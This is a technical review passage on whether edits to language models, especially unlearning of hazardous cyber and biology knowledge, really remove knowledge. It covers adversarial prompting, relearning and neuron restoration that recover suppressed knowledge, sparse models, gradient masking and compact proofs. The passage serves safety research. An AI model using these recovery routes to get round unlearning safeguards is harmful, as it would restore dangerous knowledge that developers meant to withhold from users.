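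Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning results depend on where the knowledge came from. Tests that teach a model new facts by fine-tuning and then remove them may overstate how robust unlearning is for facts from the original training. This is a problem for researchers because inventing facts is the easiest way to know exactly what a model has learned and from where.

Some developers have tried to train models to withstand retraining. Commenters on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* describe one such method, which trained a model to resist fine-tuning of all its weights but didn't protect it against LoRA.

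Removed knowledge can return even without an attack. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Doshi and Stickland in which ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data brought back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. The edits that Cheng and colleagues tested decayed in much the same way.

### Asking the question differently

Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes a controlled study that Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst published in November 2026. Models that appeared on standard tests to have forgotten specific information revealed it when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts, which required no access to the weights. The study used TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors. Researchers teach these facts to a model by fine-tuning and then try to remove them.

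*AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Microsoft study that tested four fine-tuning methods, including RMU, and two methods that only change the prompt. Adversarial prompts still retrieved the target information from models fine-tuned to forget it in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts. The rate for a model that had not unlearned anything was 87.5%, so unlearning prevented about 4% to 17% of the leaks. The models had learned these facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger would expect unlearning to look most effective on such facts.

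Success in retrieving removed knowledge depended heavily on the form of the question. Multiple-choice questions retrieved the least, between 45% and 70%, so evaluations of hazardous knowledge, which rely mostly on such questions, may miss knowledge that other questions would retrieve. In seven languages other than English, only 33 of 1,116 attempts succeeded. The model had learned the facts in English and may never have been able to give them in the other languages, so the low rate does not necessarily show that unlearning works better there.

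### Looking inside unlearned models

Tests like these show that knowledge has survived but not how unlearning hid it. Shone and Dunlap looked for the mechanism by comparing neurons before and after unlearning, using the same method they had used on backdoors. They studied public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The usual test is the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computer systems.

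*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the cybersecurity test has 1,987 questions, which a model normally answers by choosing A, B, C or D. Some models scored close to 25% after unlearning, no better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

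Ranking the right answer first is a weak form of knowledge. It doesn't show that a model could explain an attack, let alone carry one out. A model might also guess the right option from its wording, as people sometimes do, without knowing anything about the subject. But guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result, since changes inside the models brought back many more right answers.

The models suppressed answers in two main ways. In one group, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor trigger: when the model read it, something disrupted the model's later computations, and it answered badly. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test belonged to this group. This makes sense because a switch that responds to a text's topic also works on questions the unlearning data never covered. The change therefore carried over to new questions through a mechanism that left the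 knowledge in place, although developers often take such carryover as a good sign.

In the other group, which included models trained with four related algorithms, the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers and was then suppressed shortly before the output. Neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active under one of the algorithms.

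Two experiments tested whether the knowledge was still there. For models trained with two of the methods, unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. When the researchers removed only that shift, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. The correction was the same for every question, so it could hardly have supplied the right answers, which must have come from the model.

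The other experiment has had more attention, but is somewhat weaker evidence. In several of the models, which had about 460,000 neurons each, returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning was enough to make some suppressed answers rank first again. But this restores part of the original model, so it could also bring back a fact that unlearning had really erased by changing those neurons. The small number of neurons counts against this explanation. For 15 of the 18 facts they tried, Shone and Dunlap had to alter between 44 and 273 neurons to make a model lose a single fact. A few dozen neurons are too few to store many separate answers, but they could easily suppress many at once.

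*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by looking inside one of these methods. It found that RMU mostly works by adding a lot of "junk" to the residual stream in hazardous contexts. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and recovered much of its hazardous knowledge, but not all. So RMU may also have done some deeper damage, and it can be too simple to call even a single model's knowledge "removed" or "suppressed". The same could be true of the nine models in which the right answer did not usually come first. They might have lost the knowledge, or they might still have it in a form that this test missed too.

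Fine-tuning produced most of the changes in these experiments, and interpretability was used to check them. The results are good evidence for comparing models before and after any change, but they don't show that edits chosen with interpretability are better. They do show that knowing the mechanism can settle whether knowledge is gone when test scores couldn't. For example, a model that disrupts its own computations whenever its input is about hacking has not lost its knowledge of hacking.

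Whether suppression is enough depends on what access people have to the model. If users can only send prompts, and the developer watches for unusual ones, a reliable block may be enough, although the Microsoft study suggests that current blocks are not very reliable. Someone who can download the weights has more ways to recover the knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that researchers can't currently certify that any unlearning method in use has removed knowledge rather than just concealed it. It recommends testing against attackers who know which method the developer used.

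### Training only the parts that store a fact

If ordinary unlearning mostly leaves knowledge in the model and keeps the model from expressing it, a developer who knew where the knowledge was stored might remove it more effectively by changing that part of the model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning only selected components. Some selection methods, such as causal tracing, favour components that have a large effect on the final answer. The alternative was to look for the MLPs that retrieve a fact, where information such as an athlete's sport first enters the residual stream.

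The choice of which components to train made a large difference. On facts about athletes and facts from CounterFact, training the MLPs that retrieve a fact removed it more robustly than training other components. The removal held up better when questions came in a different format, was harder to reverse by relearning, and had fewer side effects. Some edits targeted this way also disrupted the old knowledge remaining in the model's activations more than any alternative did.

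This can be reconciled with the finding by Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is almost useless for choosing a layer to edit. They measured whether an edit changed the model's answers, not whether the old answers could return, and causal tracing was one of the methods that did worse here too. An edit near the output can change an answer just as well as an edit to the MLPs that retrieve the fact. The difference appears only when a new kind of question or a little retraining reaches the fact by another route. An edit's location may therefore matter more for removing knowledge than for replacing it.

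Such an edit is useful to a checker mainly because it comes with a prediction they can test without retraining the model. If the edited MLPs were the source of the information about an athlete's sport, a simple classifier trained on the activations in later layers should no longer be able to identify the sport. If the classifier still can, that is strong evidence that the information remains. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because it may have taken a form that the classifier can't read.

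The facts in these experiments were simple, such as which sport an athlete plays. Hazardous knowledge is rarely a list of pairs like athlete and sport. Knowing how to break into a computer system, for example, involves programming, networking and a lot of general reasoning, and it isn't clear which MLPs "retrieve" that.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tries to extend the approach to hazardous capabilities. It uses 20% of the questions in each part of WMDP to locate the capability, 30% to estimate which directions it occupies, 30% to strengthen the change, and 20% to test it. The cybersecurity test therefore has about 400 questions that weren't used to design the edit, which guards against a location that fits only the questions used to find it. The study measures both whether the model picks the right answer and how much that answer's score differs from the others. This margin can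 reveal knowledge that accuracy misses, as it did when Shone and Dunlap compared answer probabilities. But accuracy remains the main measure of forgetting, so the study's main result would be open to the same doubt as the scores of the 23 models.

Localisation can also help by showing what not to change. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) starts from the view that ordinary training alone deactivates capabilities without removing them. It therefore finds the directions that a fact shares with much other text and excludes them from the unlearning update, so that training has to change what is specific to the fact. This is closer to AlphaEdit's protected directions than to finding a component and removing it, and it suggests that the information useful for unlearning may not be a location.

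### Switching off features

Sparse autoencoders make it easier to understand what is being chosen for removal, because each feature comes with a description, but early results were discouraging. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, 2024) found that intervening on several features at once could make a model unlearn several topics, but with side effects at least as large as those of RMU. They concluded that either the autoencoders or the interventions would have to improve before the approach could match fine-tuning.

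Khoriaty and colleagues tried to improve the intervention. In Gemma 2 2B, they looked for features that were often active on hazardous biology texts but almost never on harmless ones. Their first method sets any of these features to a large negative value once it passes a small threshold. When any of them becomes active, the second method instead changes a different feature, one whose description connects it with refusing requests.

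The table gives percent accuracy on the biology part of WMDP and on 725 harmless questions about history, geography, computer science and human aging. Random guessing would score 25 on either.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Setting the hazardous features to a negative value | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Changing the refusal feature | 27.2 | 53.5 |

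Both feature methods reduced the model's performance on hazardous questions more than RMU did, but they also reduced its performance on harmless questions more. To combine the two results, the team multiplied the share of harmless knowledge that survived by the share of hazardous knowledge that didn't, after allowing for guessing. RMU scored 0.81 and the feature methods scored 0.80 and 0.82, so they practically tied. This is still a better result for feature methods than Farrell and colleagues found.

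The side effects could also be worse than the table suggests. One would most expect them in harmless biology, but the only questions close to that subject are those on human aging. Khoriaty and colleagues also note that they chose their features by contrasting hazardous biology with harmless biology, while RMU had only general text from Wikipedia as its example of what to preserve. This slightly favours the feature methods on subjects close to biology.

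These edits don't attempt to remove knowledge. The added code detects hazardous topics and disrupts the model when one comes up. Shone and Dunlap had to find a very similar mechanism in the fine-tuned models by investigation, but here the developer built it deliberately and can show where it is. A checker needs no experiment to establish that the knowledge survives, because deleting the added code makes it available again. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge this and advise using the method only where users have no access to the weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, raises the same concern about run-time methods in general, which may suppress a model's outputs while leaving the underlying representation intact.

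The interpretability-based edit is therefore easier to verify in this case, but the check shows that it removes no knowledge. This is still useful, because a developer who releases an RMU model might sincerely believe that the knowledge is gone, while anyone who had read the code for a feature edit would know that it remains.

A permanent version has to change the weights. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) do this in *CRISP* by finding features tied to the unwanted concept in several layers, then training the model until those features stay inactive. They report that it beats earlier methods on WMDP while preserving general ability. Because the edit is in the weights, it can't be undone in the most obvious way, by deleting code.

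But the training rewards the model for keeping certain features inactive, which it could do either by losing the knowledge or by representing it in a form that the autoencoder doesn't capture. The features would look the same in either case. Barez's investigator method has the same weakness. To find out whether the knowledge was gone, a checker would need a test that played no part in the training. Retraining the model on related facts, as Deeb and Roger did, is a good candidate.

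Permanent edits are also difficult because hazardous knowledge shares weights with a model's other abilities. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* argues that removed knowledge returns because unlearning methods change these shared weights and later training changes them again. Methods that first find the parts most engaged with a topic, and unlearn only there, still overwrite values inside parts that the finished model keeps. The paper proposes moving hazardous knowledge into parts that a developer can remove entirely, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes work with a similar aim.

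## Whether a model's parts are separate enough to edit one at a time

A developer can delete part of a model without side effects only if the model doesn't need that part for anything else. How easy an edit is to check therefore depends partly on the model's structure. If every component had one job and a few connections, a checker could learn what an edit affects from a description of the job, and could look for side effects by following the connections. The description is much less useful if components do many unrelated jobs or connect to everything.

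A component can respond to only one thing without being separate from the rest of the model. For example, a neuron might respond only to the Titanic but still add its output to a stream that every later layer takes as input.

For years, many researchers believed that the neurons of ordinary language models had neither property, and they usually explained this by superposition. In 2023, an Anthropic team rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

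### Neurons with one main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a "pole." Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights.

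Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so benefits if people believe models are readable. The essay calls its argument a working hypothesis and its audits preliminary. It also says that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. The Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

Which concepts share a neuron matters more for checking edits. According to the superposition account, a network that runs out of neurons puts unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they don't interfere with one another. Cammarata tested this on InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Adding later improvements in network design, without changing the size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions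 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, and did not combine unrelated ones.

Most of the remaining mixtures seem to arise as a neuron comes to detect more things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Removing this neuron could affect how a model handles text about home repairs. A checker who had only the label "iy" probably wouldn't test for that, but one who knew how the neuron had developed would know to. If neurons combined concepts arbitrarily, knowing their history wouldn't help, and the checker would have to search everywhere.

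The models in the unlearning experiments had about 460,000 neurons each, or 920,000 poles. Even if only 2–4% of the poles were not understood, that would be roughly 18,000 to 37,000 poles.

In a companion study, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, examined how neurons interact as well as what text activates them. For each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some neurons combined unrelated concepts, such as one that represents Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

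Ordinary tests will probably miss any damage to a rare mode. In the same study, a language model given a neuron's description could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A checker could use such text to test an edited neuron on inputs where the edit matters most, but only for the modes that the description mentions.

All these results depend on the text the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the two Goodfire studies, testingthewaters (2026) asks what the studies' prompts and documents contained and suggests trying harder cases. These include nonsense, patterns a model must learn from the prompt itself, the unusual tokens that make models malfunction, and prompts designed to defeat safety training. An attacker would use prompts of the last kind, so a neuron description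 that holds only for ordinary text would be little help in checking an edit meant to stop attacks.

Researchers also disagree about what it means for a neuron to have a single function. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in current use. A neuron might activate on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play a single causal role, or be impossible to split into smaller components. A neuron can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, one that activates on a coherent set of inputs may still have several effects on the rest of the model. The causal role matters most for verification, because an edit changes those effects.

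### One contribution at a time, but many neurons per fact

Shone and Dunlap, who work with Anthropic, studied the effects of neurons more directly. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so they treat it as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts.

The finding that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once doesn't imply that each neuron serves only one purpose. The neuron that adds "John" for both the Gospel and the password cracker adds a single concept each time, so this measure doesn't count it as mixing concepts. Zeroing it could still weaken the model's recall of both facts. A checker therefore needs to know every context in which the model uses a neuron, as well as what the neuron adds.

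Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. A checker could then interpret similar vectors the same way in those layers. This may help explain why ROME can insert a fact at almost any layer.

Removing a fact is harder. Making a model get one fact wrong usually took changes to dozens or hundreds of neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still work out how the model recalls it. But the model uses the same concepts for other facts. If removing a fact means changing 100 neurons, each with one clear job, a person can check the edit, but has to read 100 descriptions and test 100 sets of possible side effects, plus any that appear only when several neurons change together.

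### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire measured sparsity in one model. In November 2026, a group writing as inneratom-ai repeated the measurements on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. For each model, the group measured how many of the most active neurons it had to keep on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%, the rise that Tigges and colleagues had accepted.

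Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many on each token. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which use all their weights on every token.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
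|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For checking an edit, the number of active neurons matters more than the share of neurons that are active, because each active neuron could respond to the edit, compensate for it or pass it on. If pairs of neurons can interact, a twentyfold increase in active neurons means about 420 times as many pairs.

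However, the 286,000 neurons are those needed to preserve the model's whole prediction across all kinds of text. A single behaviour can depend on far fewer. In one earlier experiment, about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. The new measurements also don't contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main function, because each neuron could be easy to describe even if the model used 286,000 of them on a token. The group plans a separate study of that claim.

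They also question how sparse the model in the Goodfire study really is. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. One shared expert processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept about 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but they kept all of the shared expert. Counting the shared expert, inneratom-ai put the proportion of neurons kept at about 18%. When they ranked all the neurons together, they had to keep 12% to stay within the same limit.

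Some of the apparent tidiness may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed to respond to few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet repeated this test on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token being processed. If the effect is general, an edit to an earlier layer could make a neuron's description inaccurate by changing which tokens reach the neuron.

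### Directions that combine unexpectedly

Many interpretability-based edits add or remove a direction rather than change individual neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons, mainly because the stream needs compression much more and because overlap everywhere would create too much noise for the model to compute reliably. If this is right, the effects of zeroing a neuron should usually be easier to contain than those of removing a direction from the stream. The overlapping refusal directions in Llama 2 illustrate how editing a direction can go wrong.

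Two directions that each work as labeled can have a different effect when combined. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two steering vectors that each made a model perform a particular task. Adding both made it perform a third, unrelated task. Hewitt also trained a single vector that made a model perform a different task at each of four strengths.

Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so most pairs of edits may behave much more simply. But a checker who approves two edits separately can't assume they are safe together, and a dishonest developer could deliberately construct a pair that is safe separately but not together. The checker also can't assume that halving the strength of a tested edit will only weaken its effect. Hewitt concludes that researchers should expect a network to respond to interventions in complex ways, and should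 focus on strong evaluations.

### Training a model with few connections

Developers could avoid some of these problems by training models whose parts are easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

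The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, the team looked for a circuit, the smallest set of components that could still perform the task with every other component frozen at its average activation.

In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron in the first layer is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a quotation has opened. A second neuron in that layer is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. There, a positive signal makes the model produce a double mark, and a negative signal a single one.

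The circuit has 12 nodes (the points where a component reads, computes or writes a value) and 9 connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in all, which leaves only 32 others through which a change to these components could directly affect the model. A checker could examine each of the 32, but would still have to consider indirect effects, because they lead to other components with connections of their own. By comparison, a single neuron in GPT-2 XL has 3,200 connections, because it reads from and writes to all 1,600 numbers in the residual stream.

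Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit severely damaged performance, so the remaining parts of the model did not make up for the loss.

Knowing a circuit also let the team predict failures. In another task, the model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. An attention head estimates how deeply nested the list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. In simplified form, it computes

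$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $b_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise. If $s$ is high enough, the model closes two brackets. With two opening brackets in 10 tokens, $s$ is 0.2. With the same two brackets in 40 tokens, it is only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 produced by a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a simple one.

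The model made the predicted mistake on long lists, even with all its other components in place, and so did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment earlier in the code also caused it to close a simple list twice. Few rival explanations would predict these errors.

Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple for examination by hand, and each still took about a day of a researcher's work. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components that the team left out of their account have another 1,217. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

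Even single weights seem easier to interpret in sparse models. In an ordinary (dense) model, one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so changing it to edit one circuit may affect the others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

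Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. They don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable models. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the models more capable and easier to interpret, but the team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

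One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest building sparse models only for narrow, important behaviours such as deception. The edit would then apply to a useful model, but a checker would have to verify the translation as well as the circuit.

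### Choosing where knowledge will go

A developer who mainly wants to be able to delete certain knowledge doesn't need the whole model to be readable. It may be enough to decide in advance which weights will hold that knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this. In ordinary training, each example can change any weight in the model. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on the example, so that text about a chosen subject updates only a chosen region, which the developer can later delete.

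Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking. They divide the weights into a small removable set $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ and the rest, $\theta_{\text{retain}}$. For text that they have labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject, the training step is

$$\theta_{\text{forget}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{forget}} - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}} L, \qquad \theta_{\text{retain}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{retain}}$$

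where $L$ is the prediction error and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The removable weights learn from the text, and the others stay as they were. On some of the text about other subjects, the model has to work with the removable weights set to zero, so that it learns to do without them. All remaining text trains the model normally. After training, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero.

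Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to make its knowledge of biology removable. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for that knowledge. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. At any given level of general performance, deleting the set-aside weights left the model worse at biology than either comparison model.

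This experiment comes unusually close to meeting the definition of removal that requires comparison with a model that never saw the material. The filtered models still saw some biology in other Wikipedia articles, but they are much closer to that standard than anything available for most large models. The team fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

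| Method | Steps to regain biology | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology and related articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

After gradient masking, the model relearned biology about as slowly as a filtered model, which had been trained on little of it. After RMU, relearning was much faster. The gradient-masked model relearned slightly more slowly than the first filtered model, possibly because it was slightly weaker overall. When the team compared it with a filtered model with the same general performance, the two relearned at the same rate in the later stages.

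Gradient masking needed only about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance as an ordinary model. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the masked model performed between the two filtered models, so it kept some related knowledge that stricter filtering would have removed.

Gradient masking also tolerated labelling mistakes, which matters because nobody can label every dangerous passage in a large collection of text. To test this, the team trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its Spanish, and deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This is probably because unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates the removable weights too, once they have begun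 to handle Spanish.

A deletion of this kind avoids the problem of locating knowledge in a finished model, because the developer decided where it would go. The checker can confirm that the weights in the removable region are zero. Whether the knowledge was only in that region depends on how the model was trained, so the checker also needs the training records, a relearning test, or preferably both. The developer must choose the subject before training, so the method suits a known category such as dangerous biology, but it can't correct a fact or remove a bad habit that nobody foresaw. As with filtering, a user may be able to supply the missing information in the prompt.

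### Whether the results apply to large models

Weight-sparse models are too expensive to replace today's leading systems, as Gao and colleagues agree. For gradient masking, expense is a much weaker objection than the small size of the models tested. The largest model that Shilov and colleagues trained was far smaller than those in wide use, and too small for tests of dangerous abilities such as WMDP to give meaningful results. The team therefore measured how well it predicted text about biology, which may not reveal whether it could help someone do harm. Biology also made up almost 4% of the training text, probably a larger share than dangerous material would.

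In the Spanish experiments, the proportion of unlabelled knowledge that leaked into the permanent weights fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is some evidence that size will help. If the trend continued, larger models would tolerate labelling errors better, whereas filtering might need more accurate labels as models grow. But an eightfold range is a weak basis for predictions about models thousands of times larger.

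Mixture-of-experts models offer a way to apply the idea to existing systems because their experts already form separate blocks. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* proposes moving hazardous knowledge into a group of target experts after a model's main training. Hazardous text updates only the target experts, while general text updates only the original ones. The router cannot choose the target experts during training on general text, so the original experts have to support the model's general abilities by themselves. Any hazardous knowledge in the original experts should then decay because nothing reinforces it.

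The method would spare a developer the expense of retraining from scratch. But it freezes the attention heads, the shared experts and the other parts that every token uses, so any hazardous knowledge already in those parts would stay there when the developer removes the target experts. A checker could confirm from the files that the target experts were gone, but would need a relearning test to find out how much hazardous knowledge remained in the frozen parts.

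## What can be proved about an edit

A relearning test, like any test, covers only what somebody has tried. A proof can cover every input of a given kind, including inputs nobody has thought of. Only some of these proofs need an explanation of what the model's components do.

### The cost of checking every input

The most direct way to prove something about an edited model is to run it on every possible input. A small model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens and inputs of four tokens has $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, and a computer can test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ possible prompts. A computer that had tested a trillion prompts a second since the universe began would have tested fewer than $10^{30}$ of them.

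*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker who can only run the model, and who must never certify a false claim, needs a number of runs that grows in proportion to the number of inputs in the worst case, however cleverly the checker chooses the prompts. Any untested prompt could be the one that fails. Random testing needs fewer runs but gives a statistical bound instead of certainty. To be certain with fewer runs, the checker has to examine the weights and show that many inputs must produce the same kind of result.

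### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding a model makes such proofs shorter (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, no MLPs and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

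The team worked out how one model does this and confirmed that the others do the same. The attention head gives any number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, and copies whatever it attends to into the answer. Given 12, 30, 7, 25, it attends almost entirely to 30.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights, and an argument that the calculation is valid for any weights. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program assumes the value that would reduce accuracy the most, which makes this a much harsher test than ordinary ablation.

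One strategy relies mainly on the structure of the network. Attention produces a weighted average, so the model can't do worse on a sequence with mixed contents than on the worst of several simpler ones. If the model is right on [12, 30, 12, 25], [7, 30, 7, 25] and a few similar sequences, it must also be right on [12, 30, 7, 25]. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and $64^3$ is only 262,144.

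Shorter proofs need the full explanation. Attention rises steadily with the size of a number and hardly depends on which number comes last, so a program can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the whole group. The table gives the average results for 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
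| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, using the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of sums | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude approximation of one path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the bound falls by less than five points. The next reduction in computation is much smaller and lowers the bound by another 25 points. The bound falls because the program can't show that the models are right on the remaining inputs, not because the models become less accurate. A developer who wants to certify an edit's whole scope needs a bound of 100%, because even a bound of 95% would leave room for a backdoor.

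To measure understanding, the team counted how many free numbers someone would still need to describe a model's behaviour after accepting the explanation. The count fell from about a billion for brute force to 16,000 for the cubic proof and 8,000 for most of the shorter ones, so shorter proofs corresponded to better understanding. Among proofs of the same length, those that treated attention as depending only on a number's size gave tighter bounds for models that fit this explanation more closely. These are correlations within one toy task, but they support the idea that a good explanation can replace a lot of checking.

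### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. In these models, the matrix that determines attention is nearly rank one, with a main component about 620 times as large as the next. Approximating the whole matrix by that component causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several others, and multiplying them out takes too long for a short proof. Gross and colleagues instead approximated each factor separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless.

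Depth makes this worse. Suppose an explanation is off by at most $\delta$ in each layer, and that a layer can magnify an existing error by at most a factor of $K$. The worst error after layer $\ell$ is then

$$\varepsilon_\ell = K\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta$$

With $K = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$ (invented figures), the bound is about 10 after 10 layers and about 10 million after 30. The real errors might largely cancel, but a proof can't rely on this without a reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, readable reason exists. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, which Wu, Lecomte and colleagues later produced for networks with random weights.

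Later work has extended compact proofs only a little. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them to compare two explanations of small networks that had learned a mathematical operation. In one example, the proof based on one explanation gave a lower bound of 100% on the network's accuracy, while the proof based on the other gave a lower bound of 0%. The better explanation gave a useful bound for most but not all of the trained models. An explanation that gives a bound of 0% may still be true but leave too much unexplained to shorten a proof.

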